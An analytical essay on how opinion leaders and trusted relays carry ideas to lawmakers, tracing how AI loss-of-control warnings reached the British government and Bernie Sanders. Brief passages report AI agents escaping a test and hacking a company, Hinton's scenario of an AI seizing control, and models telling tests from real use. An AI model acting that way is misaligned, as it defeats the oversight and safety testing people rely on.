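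Bakshy and colleagues recommended that marketers recruit many people and rely on their average influence. Assuming that each Twitter user charged one cent per follower for a post and that finding recruits cost nothing, the least influential users gave more than fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. Ordinary users were still the best value when finding and signing up each recruit cost $100, but at $1,000 the most influential users were. An advocate may need months of meetings to get a senator's trusted colleague to take up an idea. This is much closer to the $1,000 case, so advocates may do better to concentrate on a few people in Congress.

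Reposting a link is also a narrow kind of influence. As with the Illinois doctors, some apparent influence may have a common cause, since people who follow each other tend to share interests. But someone might also read a link and change their mind without reposting it, and the study wouldn't count that.

*Who Says What to Whom on Twitter*, a 2011 study by Shaomei Wu, Jake Hofman, Winter Mason and Watts, found that about 20,000 elite accounts, or 0.05% of users, produced half of all the tweets that people received, as Nieman Lab reported. Yet almost half of the media content that reached ordinary users came through an intermediary. Most of these intermediaries were ordinary users too, but they had more connections and saw more media content than their followers did.

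This is fairly close to what Katz and Lazarsfeld described, and it is some of the best evidence for the two-step flow at a large scale. Mediation and concentration need separate tests, because a small elite produced much of what people saw but a very large number of people relayed it.

### Fewer steps or more?

Bennett and Manheim (2006), in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, argued that campaigns were ceasing to need opinion leaders to relay their messages. A campaign that knows enough about each person can send them a suitable message directly, where once a neighbour decided what would interest a friend and put it in familiar terms. Bennett and Manheim also thought that social life had changed. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) describe the America of the original studies as a society where people belonged to many groups, and where parties, churches, unions and service clubs connected them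 and filtered what they heard. If people belong to fewer groups, they have fewer opinion leaders to consult.

The argument explains how a relay could become unnecessary, but it doesn't show that messages received directly persuade as well as a trusted person does. Relays are also common in what people share online. Serafino, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model*, studied Twitter users who shared news articles around the 2020 American election. They used retweets to reconstruct the most likely routes from news outlets to 1.7 million accounts. Only 5% of the accounts were one step from an outlet, while 55% were two steps away and 39% were three. A few were as many as nine steps away.

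The team classed politicians and people who worked for the news outlets as opinion leaders. At the second step, opinion leaders who were also among the most influential accounts in the network accounted for 31% of the connections, and the remaining opinion leaders for only 10%. Highly influential accounts that were not opinion leaders accounted for 27.5%, and ordinary users for 31.2%, so ordinary users did about as much of the relaying at this step as either group of highly influential accounts.

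Serafino and colleagues found that only 5% of accounts were one step from an outlet, while Wu's team found that about half of media content arrived directly. The results probably differ partly because Wu's team measured what people received and Serafino's measured what they retweeted. Someone who read an article on a newspaper's account but didn't retweet it would not appear in Serafino's study. Serafino's team also combined many retweets into one network and ignored their order, so the chains are plausible routes rather than the paths of particular articles.

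Long chains also occur offline. Watts and Dodds cite a 1987 study by Jacqueline Brown and Peter Reingen of personal recommendations in a fairly small population. About 90% of the chains had more than one step, and 38% involved at least four people.

### Do online creators change political views?

None of the Twitter studies could show that anyone changed their mind. Experiments can show this because researchers decide at random who sees what. For the largest recent one, described in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. They encouraged some to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Of these participants, some got creators who talked mostly about politics, and others got creators who made videos about food, fashion or comedy and occasionally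 brought in a policy issue. A comparison group followed creators who avoided politics.

Recommendations alone had little effect on what people watched, so the researchers offered some participants $20 every two weeks for passing a quiz on the videos. These participants reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group. Compared with people following non-political creators, those following either kind of progressive creator moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left on policy, a small shift but larger than campaign advertising usually achieves. They also favoured liberal over conservative causes by about ten percentage points more when choosing where to donate, but were no more likely to vote or protest.

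Part of the shift in policy views came from the comparison group, which moved to the right. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because its initially left-leaning members spent more time on social media when conservative content was doing well. The donation result does not have this problem because it also holds in comparison with people who were not encouraged to follow anyone.

The creators who seldom discussed politics (in 20% of their videos) shifted policy views about as much as the political creators (77%). Participants also rated these less political creators as more informative and trustworthy. An organisation called the Better Internet Initiative had paid them to make about ten videos each on policy issues, using topics and facts from its partners but in their own style. This is a rare case of a two-step flow in which the source, the relay and the audience are all identified.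 Managers of the initiative helped to design the study and interpret its results but had no access to the data.

The researchers also sent another group summaries of the same issues by text message and email. These direct messages generally had smaller effects than the creators did, which counts against the idea that a campaign can do without people to relay its message. The test is imperfect because the messages took much less attention than months of videos, nobody paid people to remember them, and they lacked the tailoring to each reader that Bennett and Manheim had in mind.

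Other experiments give mixed results. *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2025) found that political videos made students at an American university feel worse but seemingly did not change their political attitudes. The experiment lasted only a month, which may be too short for viewers to start trusting a creator. *Social media influencers can increase collective political beliefs and actions* (Merz and von Sikorski, 2025) found that influencers' messages made people more confident that their group could respond to a problem such as climate change, and more inclined to take political action. Such stated intentions are weak evidence of action, since Chmel's team measured what people did, including whether they voted, and found no effect.

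Unfollowing influencers can also change people's views. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports experiments in which Twitter users were paid to stop following strongly partisan accounts. Their feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months.

Chmel and colleagues call creators modern opinion leaders. But unlike the women of Decatur, a creator with half a million followers doesn't know them and can't answer most of their questions. The experiment is good evidence that a trusted messenger can change political views, but it doesn't measure how much acquaintances influence each other.

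### From millions of people to a few hundred

Congress has 535 members, and many of them know each other. In the threshold model, a lone enthusiast has trouble spreading an idea through a network this dense. A member who pays attention to 30 colleagues and has a threshold of 18% will not adopt an idea until six of them have. One famous convert would therefore have little effect, but six less prominent members whom the same colleagues watch might have a large one. Centola and Macy (2007) argue in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that when people need to hear an idea from several others before accepting it, the idea needs many ties between two groups to spread from one to the other. On this view, the bipartisan group of ten that Don Beyer and Lori Trahan led in September 2026 had a better chance of persuading House Republicans than Beyer had alone.

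However, Congress differs from the model in ways that make individuals more important. A committee chair can advance or block a bill whatever the other members think, and a bill needs a majority rather than a cascade that reaches everyone. Influential people are also much easier to identify among 535 members with known jobs than among 1.6 million Twitter users, so the poor predictions on Twitter are weak evidence that advocates cannot pick the right members to approach.

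The one-step argument may or may not apply to Congress. An advocate can easily send a briefing to every congressional office, whereas reaching a whole country requires mass media. But members still belong to parties, committees and caucuses that meet constantly, so Congress resembles the group-based society of the 1940s more than most of America now does. If Bennett and Manheim are right about why opinion leaders declined elsewhere, we should expect Congress to still have them.

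The results for online creators carry over less well to legislators, who have staff to advise them and public positions to defend, and who are not paid to watch creators. The finding about creators who rarely discuss politics may still apply loosely, since a legislator who seldom talks about AI might persuade colleagues more with one speech than a legislator who talks about it every week.

The comparison with forest fires is a reason to be cautious about crediting Jacob Coxon's post with the calls for action that followed it. If many members of Congress were already close to acting, a warning from someone else might have had the same effect.

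## Whom do lawmakers and officials believe?

Legislators have to take positions on far more bills than they can study. When political scientists asked members of Congress how they coped, many described following a colleague. This is usually called cue-taking, which means adopting a position because a trusted colleague or adviser holds it. It resembles how the women of Decatur decided what to buy, but researchers have tested cue-taking with experiments, which the Columbia group never ran.

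### Following a colleague

For *Congressmen's Voting Decisions* (1973), John Kingdon interviewed members of the House of Representatives about how they had decided particular votes. *Yeas and Nays* (1975), by Donald Matthews and James Stimson, also drew on interviews in the House. It described members who knew little about a bill and looked for someone who knew more and wanted much the same things, often a colleague on the committee that had handled it. A Democrat who shares Don Beyer's general outlook could follow him on an AI bill and usually vote as she would have after a month of study, without learning why anyone thinks an AI system might escape control.

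According to Zelizer's *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, both books conclude that cues influence a large share of the positions legislators take, and do so late in the life of a bill. But Kingdon, Matthews and Stimson had to rely on what members told them, and members choose whom to consult. People tend to associate with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Two conservatives from farming districts who eat lunch together will probably vote alike on a farm bill even if they never discuss it, and the one who decides second may believe that he followed the other.

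### Briefings assigned by lot

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, got round this problem by randomly choosing which legislators would be offered briefings on which bills. He spent a couple of years in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state, working for the caucus that offered the briefings, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He ran two studies about a year apart, each covering 16 bills, and recorded who cosponsored each bill, meaning who publicly signed on as a supporter. Most of the legislators shared office suites with one or two others, so he could also see whether a briefing for one of them changed what the others did.

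Because of the lottery, only chance separates legislators whose officemates received a briefing from those whose officemates did not. Hidden causes, such as a newspaper campaign that makes a bill popular, should therefore affect both groups about equally. The same goes for party, district and friendship. If the first group still cosponsors more often than luck would explain, the briefing must have reached them through their officemates. A growing list of supporters cannot show this, which is a reason for caution about support that seems to have spread between UK parliamentarians. Zelizer's design also kept the relationships that legislators had chosen. Earlier researchers who could isolate cause and effect had mostly studied connections that legislators had not chosen, and a legislator may pay little attention to a neighbour he did not pick.

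The *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) give estimates that do not adjust for differences between individual legislators. Each estimate is the percentage-point increase in the chance of cosponsoring a bill, compared with legislators when neither they nor their officemates were assigned to a briefing. The estimates include everyone Zelizer assigned to a briefing, whether or not they attended.

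| Who was due a briefing | Both studies | First study only |
|---|---|---|
| The legislator | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| An officemate | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Both | 12.1 | 10.5 |

In the second study, legislators who had an office to themselves and received no briefings cosponsored about 15% of the bills, so a rise of 12 points is large.

The middle row tests a two-step flow most directly, because those legislators could have got the information only from someone else. The evidence there is thin. The pooled estimate of 3.6 points has a standard error of 1.7, so it is barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect comes entirely from the second study. It amounts to about one extra cosponsorship for every 28 times that an officemate was due a briefing, which is less than one might expect from the title of Zelizer's article for general readers, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to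 follow* (2019).

The bottom row is more impressive. In the first study, briefing a legislator's officemate made no difference if the legislator had not been briefed, but it seems to have added about six points if the legislator had. Zelizer concluded that cues add to information from elsewhere, whereas the old interviews described them as a substitute for finding out. A legislator who hears a case from a staff member may feel safer acting on it after learning that an officemate has heard it too. If lawmakers respond to AI briefings in the same way, briefing an influential member and waiting for the news to spread would achieve less than briefing that member's allies as well.

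Zelizer offered a simple theory of why information should increase support at all. A legislator has some ideal outcome in mind but is unsure what a bill would do:

expected value of the bill = −(expected outcome − ideal outcome)² − uncertainty

Uncertainty here is the variance of the legislator's guess about the bill's effects. A briefing can correct the guess or make the legislator surer of the same guess. Being surer always makes the bill more attractive, because the legislator dislikes risk, and the legislator supports the bill once its value passes some threshold. Zelizer noted that the threshold could be the value of leaving the law alone. Many briefings on loss of control would have to win support by lowering that threshold, since they may do little to clarify what an AI bill would achieve but could make a legislator think worse of having no bill.

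The second study also compared briefings given by a caucus staff member with briefings given by an advocate from an interest group. Before statistical adjustment, the staff member's briefings raised cosponsorship by 16.7 points among legislators assigned to them, and the advocate's raised it by 1.4. After Zelizer adjusted for differences between bills and between legislators, the effects fell to 4.4 and 0.7 points, each with a standard error of nearly 4. The staff member's estimated effect is still larger, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether legislators believe staff more than advocates.

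The bills were also uncontroversial. Many never came to a vote, and nearly all that did passed unanimously, so a legislator who followed a colleague risked almost nothing. AI bills now have organised opponents and a lot of money at stake. Party leaders and donors may influence legislators more on such bills than an officemate does.

*Expertise, Networks, and Influence in Congress* (Fong, 2020) studies members who moved to a new committee in the middle of a term, because Christian Fong could not assign anything at random. According to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, a member's usual cosponsors began to vote with that member more often after the move, specifically on the new committee's subjects. Homophily cannot easily explain the shift, because their friendship and general politics had presumably not changed when the member moved. However, a committee seat brings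 power as well as knowledge, and some colleagues may have been courting a person who could now help their bills.

Lawmakers also take cues from interest groups. Alison Craig, a political scientist who studies these groups, said in UT Austin's *Cue taking and the early legislative process with Alison Craig* that the most influential groups in the earliest stages of a bill are those with a high degree of what she and her colleagues call social power. The number of groups matters less. On this account, a new AI bill would gain more from the support of a few such groups than from that of many groups without social power.

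### Research findings given straight to mayors

Cue-taking research starts from the assumption that politicians lack the time or training to use evidence themselves. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments to test what happens when mayors and other officials of Brazilian towns are given evidence directly.

The first experiment took place at conferences in 2017 and 2018, where 764 officials from 579 municipalities each spent half an hour alone with a tablet. They first estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own town. The average guess was 0.42 standard deviations, about twice what a Brazilian pupil gains from an extra year of high school. They could then use lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to bid for the result of a real evaluation, described only by its location and the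 number of children in it. On average they bid 45 of their 100 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% bid something. Most of them received the result free whatever they had bid, so the researchers could measure its effect on people who were not especially keen to see it.

Someone who wants an accurate estimate should combine the old guess with the new finding, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable:

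new estimate = (1 − π) × old estimate + π × study's finding

π = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of finding)

The officials revised their estimates roughly one-third of the way toward a study's finding. An official who expected an effect of 0.5 and then saw a study that found 0.2 would typically move to about 0.4. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave more weight to good news or to results that confirmed what they already believed.

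The officials were worse at judging how far to trust a study. The Colombian evaluation covered 1,420 children and the Jamaican one 130, so by this formula the Colombian result deserved about 11 times as much weight relative to the officials' own guesses, but they gave it only 1.8 times as much. Officials also differed widely. About 28% did not change their guesses at all and 15% moved away from the finding, although some of this is because they could answer only in steps of 0.1.

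Changing an answer on a tablet commits nobody to act, so the second experiment looked at policy. It concerned letters reminding people to pay their taxes, a cheap measure that had worked in several randomised trials. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending a convention in late 2016 and invited them to a 45-minute session on the evidence. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the town halls and asked whether they sent reminders.

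Hjort and colleagues compared all the invited towns with all the uninvited ones, whether or not the invited mayors attended, because those who chose to attend may already have been more interested in tax collection. They then scaled up the difference to account for invited mayors who stayed away. They estimated that attending raised the chance of using reminders by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. The margin of error runs from about zero to 21 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

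In the tablet experiment, officials gave the studies considerable weight even though nobody they knew vouched for them. It is less clear whether the findings presented at the convention needed a trusted messenger. An experienced local instructor presented them at a meeting of the National Confederation of Municipalities, which mayors trust and to which over 80% of Brazilian towns belong, and the invitations also mentioned Columbia and Harvard. Hjort and colleagues acknowledged that mayors might respond differently to a think tank or a newspaper, and that a recommendation from the same people without the evidence might have worked as well.

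The finding, which could reach mayors with little help, also seems to have reached tax officials through them. When interviewers asked how much reminder letters increase tax payments, the heads of tax departments whose mayors had attended gave answers closer to the research figure of 12%, even though only mayors had been invited. The mayors had probably told them about the finding or given them the printed summary.

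Reminder letters are an especially easy policy to promote with evidence. They cost little, few people object to them, a mayor can order them without anyone else's approval, and several trials measured the same effect. Nobody can run a trial of losing control of a superintelligent system, so a lawmaker who hears a warning about it is likely to depend more on who is giving the warning. The Brazilian results apply better to narrower questions that an experiment can answer, such as whether a model helped novices with a laboratory task.

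### Emails about AI

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, ran an experiment about AI with state legislative offices. In late 2021, they and a non-partisan think tank emailed more than 7,300 of these offices, almost every one in the United States, to invite them to a webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports the results.

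Each office received one of six versions at random. Each version contained a story, expert information with fact sheets, or only background on the think tank, and presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on a link to further material, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

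Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with emails that gave only background, and stories raised it by 34%. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the story. The ethical and economic versions did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* that this was true in both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

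The experiment measured engagement, not belief. A click shows that someone in an office, quite possibly an aide, wanted to know more, but not that the legislator read the material, agreed with it or voted differently. The plain email also gave people less to click on than a story or a fact sheet did, which could account for part of the gap. The Schiffs varied the message, but every email came from the same think tank. Their result therefore shows that an unsolicited email can win some attention for AI, but not whether a trusted sender would have won more.

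None of the stories was about AI escaping human control. Legislators may react quite differently to the usual story about superintelligence, which is a forecast, than to a real arrest with a victim and a date.

### Whom legislators say they listen to

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a follow-up survey in which 129 state legislators from 44 states ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Academic researchers and think tanks, treated as a single group, came second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. On the ethical and social effects of AI, both parties ranked them second. The parties differed most over private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats.

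Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part in the survey, and those who did may well have been unusually interested in AI or unusually favorable toward professors. They answered in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The survey compared experts with groups such as the media and the United Nations, but not with colleagues or staff, so the ranking cannot show whether legislators prefer an academic to a fellow legislator.

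Jacobson and colleagues added case studies to their survey, including two AI bills in Colorado. In 2021 insurers fought civil rights and consumer groups over a bill on the use of AI in setting prices. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes. This fits the idea that academics can reassure both parties, but the second bill also faced far less opposition from industry, with only two witnesses against it, and that could explain the votes instead.

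Lawmakers get much of their information through staff. Kirshenbaum (2024), in *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, described congressional aides as the people who link members with knowledge, draft their bills and recommend what to do, and complained that researchers had largely overlooked them. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024) cites earlier findings that state legislators with an education in science or engineering are also trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues. It suggests that such people may have more influence than outside bodies because they already have relationships with the people they advise.

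Aides also need sources of information. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026) argued that Congress needs independent in-house expertise so that it can rely less on industry briefings and on fellows, specialists who work in its offices for a limited time. Demand for expertise is growing. By Transformer's count, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year.

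Some officials now consult AI tools instead of people. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta. In it, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research on policy. Penta asked about topics in general, not about AI policy. Still, Katz's hypothesis doesn't obviously account for an aide who asks a chatbot whether AI could escape human control. The chatbot summarizes what various sources have written, no colleague or scientist vouches for the summary, and the chatbot's maker has an interest in the answer.

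### When experts act as a group

Experts can also influence a government together over many years, which a study of single briefings would miss. The political scientist Peter Haas set out the best-known theory of this in 1992, and called such groups epistemic communities. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, quotes his definition, "professionals with recognised expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose knowledge bears on policy and whose authority others accept. The members also share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. The economics profession as a whole disagrees about too much to be an epistemic community, but a group of economists who agree on the causes of inflation and all want an independent central bank would be one.

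In Haas's account, a group of experts can influence policy when officials are uncertain. Ministers facing an unfamiliar problem may not know what their country's interest is, so advisers can shape what the government wants as well as how it pursues it. The experts also have to agree, since a politician who hears conflicting advice can choose whichever is more convenient. And they need access to decision-makers, through official posts or regular contact.

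Mai'a Cross, another political scientist, later extended the list, which Belfield used to argue that AI researchers were already an epistemic community by 2020. In Cross's version, experts have more influence when the issue is prominent as well as uncertain, when there are respected figures, and when the experts' aims fit the norms of the institutions they are addressing. They do better early on, or while officials are handling the details away from party politics. They also need to be more credible and more united than their rivals.

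Nuclear arms control is a standard example. From the late 1950s, some American scientists and strategists argued that missile defences would make both superpowers less safe. If one side could shoot down some of the other's missiles, the other would build more to be sure of getting through, and in a crisis each would have more reason to strike first. The idea was hard to accept because defending one's own cities seems harmless. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put the argument to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin rejected it angrily. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

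The scientists had all three of Haas's advantages to some degree. No one had fought a nuclear war, so generals could not claim much more experience of it than physicists. Some had advised presidents, and others met their Soviet counterparts at private conferences. But the treaty had other causes too. Missile defences were expensive and did not work well, and both governments wanted better relations. It is hard to say how much the experts added, and scholars who pick a case because the experts got their way will tend to overestimate the influence of experts.

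In 1969 the Senate debated whether to build an American missile defence system, and well-known scientists and strategists testified on both sides. The senators split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop the system, and the vice-president's vote saved it. The scientists who opposed missile defence had more success with the officials who negotiated the treaty than with a legislature voting in public, as we would expect from Cross's conditions.

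## How did AI risk arguments reach governments?

Some of the scientists who argued against missile defence had already advised presidents. Most of the people who first developed the argument that humans could lose control of AI had no such access. For almost a decade, governments knew of the argument but did little about it.

### Before 2023

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out the argument for AI risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, made it more credible among researchers by making a similar argument himself. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Max Tegmark helped found, published an open letter asking for more research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

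The Obama White House considered superintelligence in an October 2016 report on the future of AI and concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy. In their National AI Strategy of September 2021, British ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, but they did not propose a law to deal with that risk.

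Before 2023, these governments had already heard about AI risk from books, letters and their own advisers. They had put the idea aside, and they lacked a reason to treat it as urgent. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave them part of that reason, since any minister could now try a capable system at home. This makes it hard to say how much of what followed was due to the scientists who spoke up in the next few months.

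### Hinton and a sentence about extinction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed, according to the news site Common Dreams, but the AI companies did not pause. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, as he once had.

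Hinton was a source on that subject, but his explanation of why a cleverer machine might be dangerous was much older. In September 2026 he was still giving a version of it that Bostrom's readers would recognise. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his example of an AI that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. Hinton added that a really smart system would see that nobody meant this, but might still take control because control is useful for almost any task.

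On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed, as did hundreds of academics and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science.

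The statement contains no argument, so anyone it persuaded must have been persuaded by the names of its signatories. It is short enough to quote in full, which makes its spread unusually easy to trace. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament that September. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted it in a speech in October. Almost three years after its release, Bernie Sanders cited it at an event in the Capitol and complained that the Senate had still had "no serious discussion" of the threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

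The statement meets the trust condition for a two-step flow better than it meets the other three. It also meets the mediation condition, since most signatories endorsed a claim that other people had developed. Concentration is harder to judge, because hundreds of people signed but one small organisation chose the wording, and politicians who mention the statement tend to name the same few signatories.

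The statement does worst on separation, because three of its best-known signatories ran companies building the technology. Their signatures can be read as an admission against their own interest, which ought to make the warning more believable. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* notes the opposite reading, that talk of doom is another way to hype the product. Either way, someone who heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI might be deadly was not hearing an independent opinion.

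Quoting a statement also doesn't show that it changed anything. Von der Leyen and Sunak both already had plans for AI when they read the statement aloud, and may just have found it useful.

### The British summit

Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 24 May 2023, six days before the scientists' extinction statement appeared. Downing Street's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed.

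Ian Hogarth, the technology investor whom Sunak's government then put in charge, fits the term "relay" almost exactly. He had followed the field for years and knew many of the people in it. In April 2023 he published an essay in the *Financial Times* that urged companies to slow what he called the race to "God-like AI". In June the government made him chair of a new taskforce on advanced AI, with £100 million to spend. Bengio joined its advisory board, as did Paul Christiano, a researcher who had led work on alignment at OpenAI. Matt Clifford, another technology investor, helped lead preparations for an international summit.

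The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

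Even a sceptic used Hogarth's phrase when describing AI risk to senators. Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, doubted the doomsday scenarios in a statement to a Senate forum on AI. She introduced the idea behind them as what Hogarth had "dubbed" God-like AI and cited his "now-viral" article, although Bostrom had published his book on the subject nine years earlier.

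Of all governments, Britain's fits the two-step account most closely. A few people whom the prime minister trusted took an argument from specialists and put it in terms he could use. But recruitment may explain more than persuasion does. The news organisation Politico wrote in October 2023 that researchers tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time and gives great weight to risks of extinction, "now largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Christiano and Bengio were already convinced of the risk when they arrived. Once Sunak had decided to take the risk seriously and had chosen Hogarth, much of the rest depended on whom Hogarth knew.

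### Relaying by committee

At Bletchley, governments also asked Bengio to chair a scientific report on advanced AI, similar to the UN climate panel's reports. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in Delhi. More than 100 experts worked on it, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated people to advise them.

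A team of writers summarises published research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. The nominated advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. They recommend no policies. In the 2026 edition they reported, among other findings, that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

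The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the field's most formal channel to governments, and its procedure makes up for a weakness in the informal ones. Bengio has campaigned on loss of control and researches how to prevent it, so a minister who relied on his word alone would be trusting someone with a position to defend. In the report he has to cite other people's work, and the minister's own nominee has seen the drafts. The minister can therefore rely partly on the procedure, and the sources of the claims are more separate from the person relaying them than in a private briefing from Bengio.

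The International AI Safety Report reached governments, but its treatment of loss of control is cautious. It lists loss of control as one danger among many, alongside fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. When Bengio released a shorter update in October 2025, Connor Leahy, who now directs the campaign group ControlAI's work in the US, called it disheartening that the update didn't mention superintelligence, extinction or loss of control.

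It is hard to find a policy that a government adopted because of the report. Governments were already worried when they commissioned it, and some have since become less worried. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who advises the Chinese government, told Sanders in April 2026 that the summits and UN efforts were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be".

### How Sanders came to propose a ban

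Sanders is the best individual lawmaker to trace because he has done so much of his learning about AI in public. That learning did not begin with a safety researcher. In 2025, as quoted in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, he repeated a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Sanders drew his own conclusion that workers, not just wealthy shareholders, should benefit from AI.

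On 18 November 2025, Bernie Sanders shared a stage with Geoffrey Hinton at Georgetown University. *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment* (Combs, 2025) and the university's own account, *AI* (Georgetown's Institute of Politics and Public Service), both emphasise jobs. Hinton said that if AI becomes as smart as people, it will be able to do any new job that a displaced worker might move to. Sanders said the issue was "who controls it and who benefits from it", much the same view he had held of most industries for 50 years. Hinton gave that view scientific backing, and at that point seems to have added to a worry Sanders already had.

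Sanders's newer worry about AI grew over the following months. By January 2026 he had said that the science-fiction fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people may have thought. He met Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers in Berkeley, and heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction directly from a man who had done as much as anyone to develop it. On 25 February he told the Senate that the world was at the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history", according to the Congressional Record (2026).

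Sanders used almost the same sentence to open a panel in the Capitol on 29 April. The panellists were Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and, by video link, the Chinese scholars Xue and Zeng Yi. By then Sanders was openly relaying other people's warnings. After describing companies that build machines they do not understand, he told the audience that this was "not just Bernie Sanders talking" and quoted Bengio, Hinton and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member. All four panellists said that Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction was not exaggerated, and Tegmark thought it was too low.

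From the summer, Sanders relied more on what the companies said. He met Altman privately for an hour, and they mostly discussed public ownership of AI (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*). In July OpenAI admitted that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test and hacked the software company Hugging Face. In August Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asking them to "stand by your words" and pause development (TechRepublic, *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development*). In early September he announced that he would introduce a ban on superintelligence, and said he was doing so because company leaders admitted they were losing control. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban.

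Sanders's proposal may have come from the April panel, where Zeng mentioned that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for work on superintelligence to stop. About four months before announcing his bill, Sanders had spent an evening with at least three people who had endorsed something like it. The idea could also have come from Yudkowsky, whom Sanders had met and who has wanted a ban for longer.

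Jacob Coxon's post came a few days after the announcement, so it cannot have caused the bill. But Sanders did use the post to appeal to his colleagues. In a letter obtained by Curi (2026, *Scoop*), Sanders invited senators to a private briefing on 16 September, pointed to the post and wrote that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions".

The briefing went ahead, and Hinton was one of the speakers. He told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In a later interview he said that senators had responded to a comparison with medicines, which American regulators check for safety before they go on sale. If so, the argument that senators took up most readily was about how to regulate AI, a subject on which Hinton has no special expertise. They could repeat it without taking a view on human extinction.

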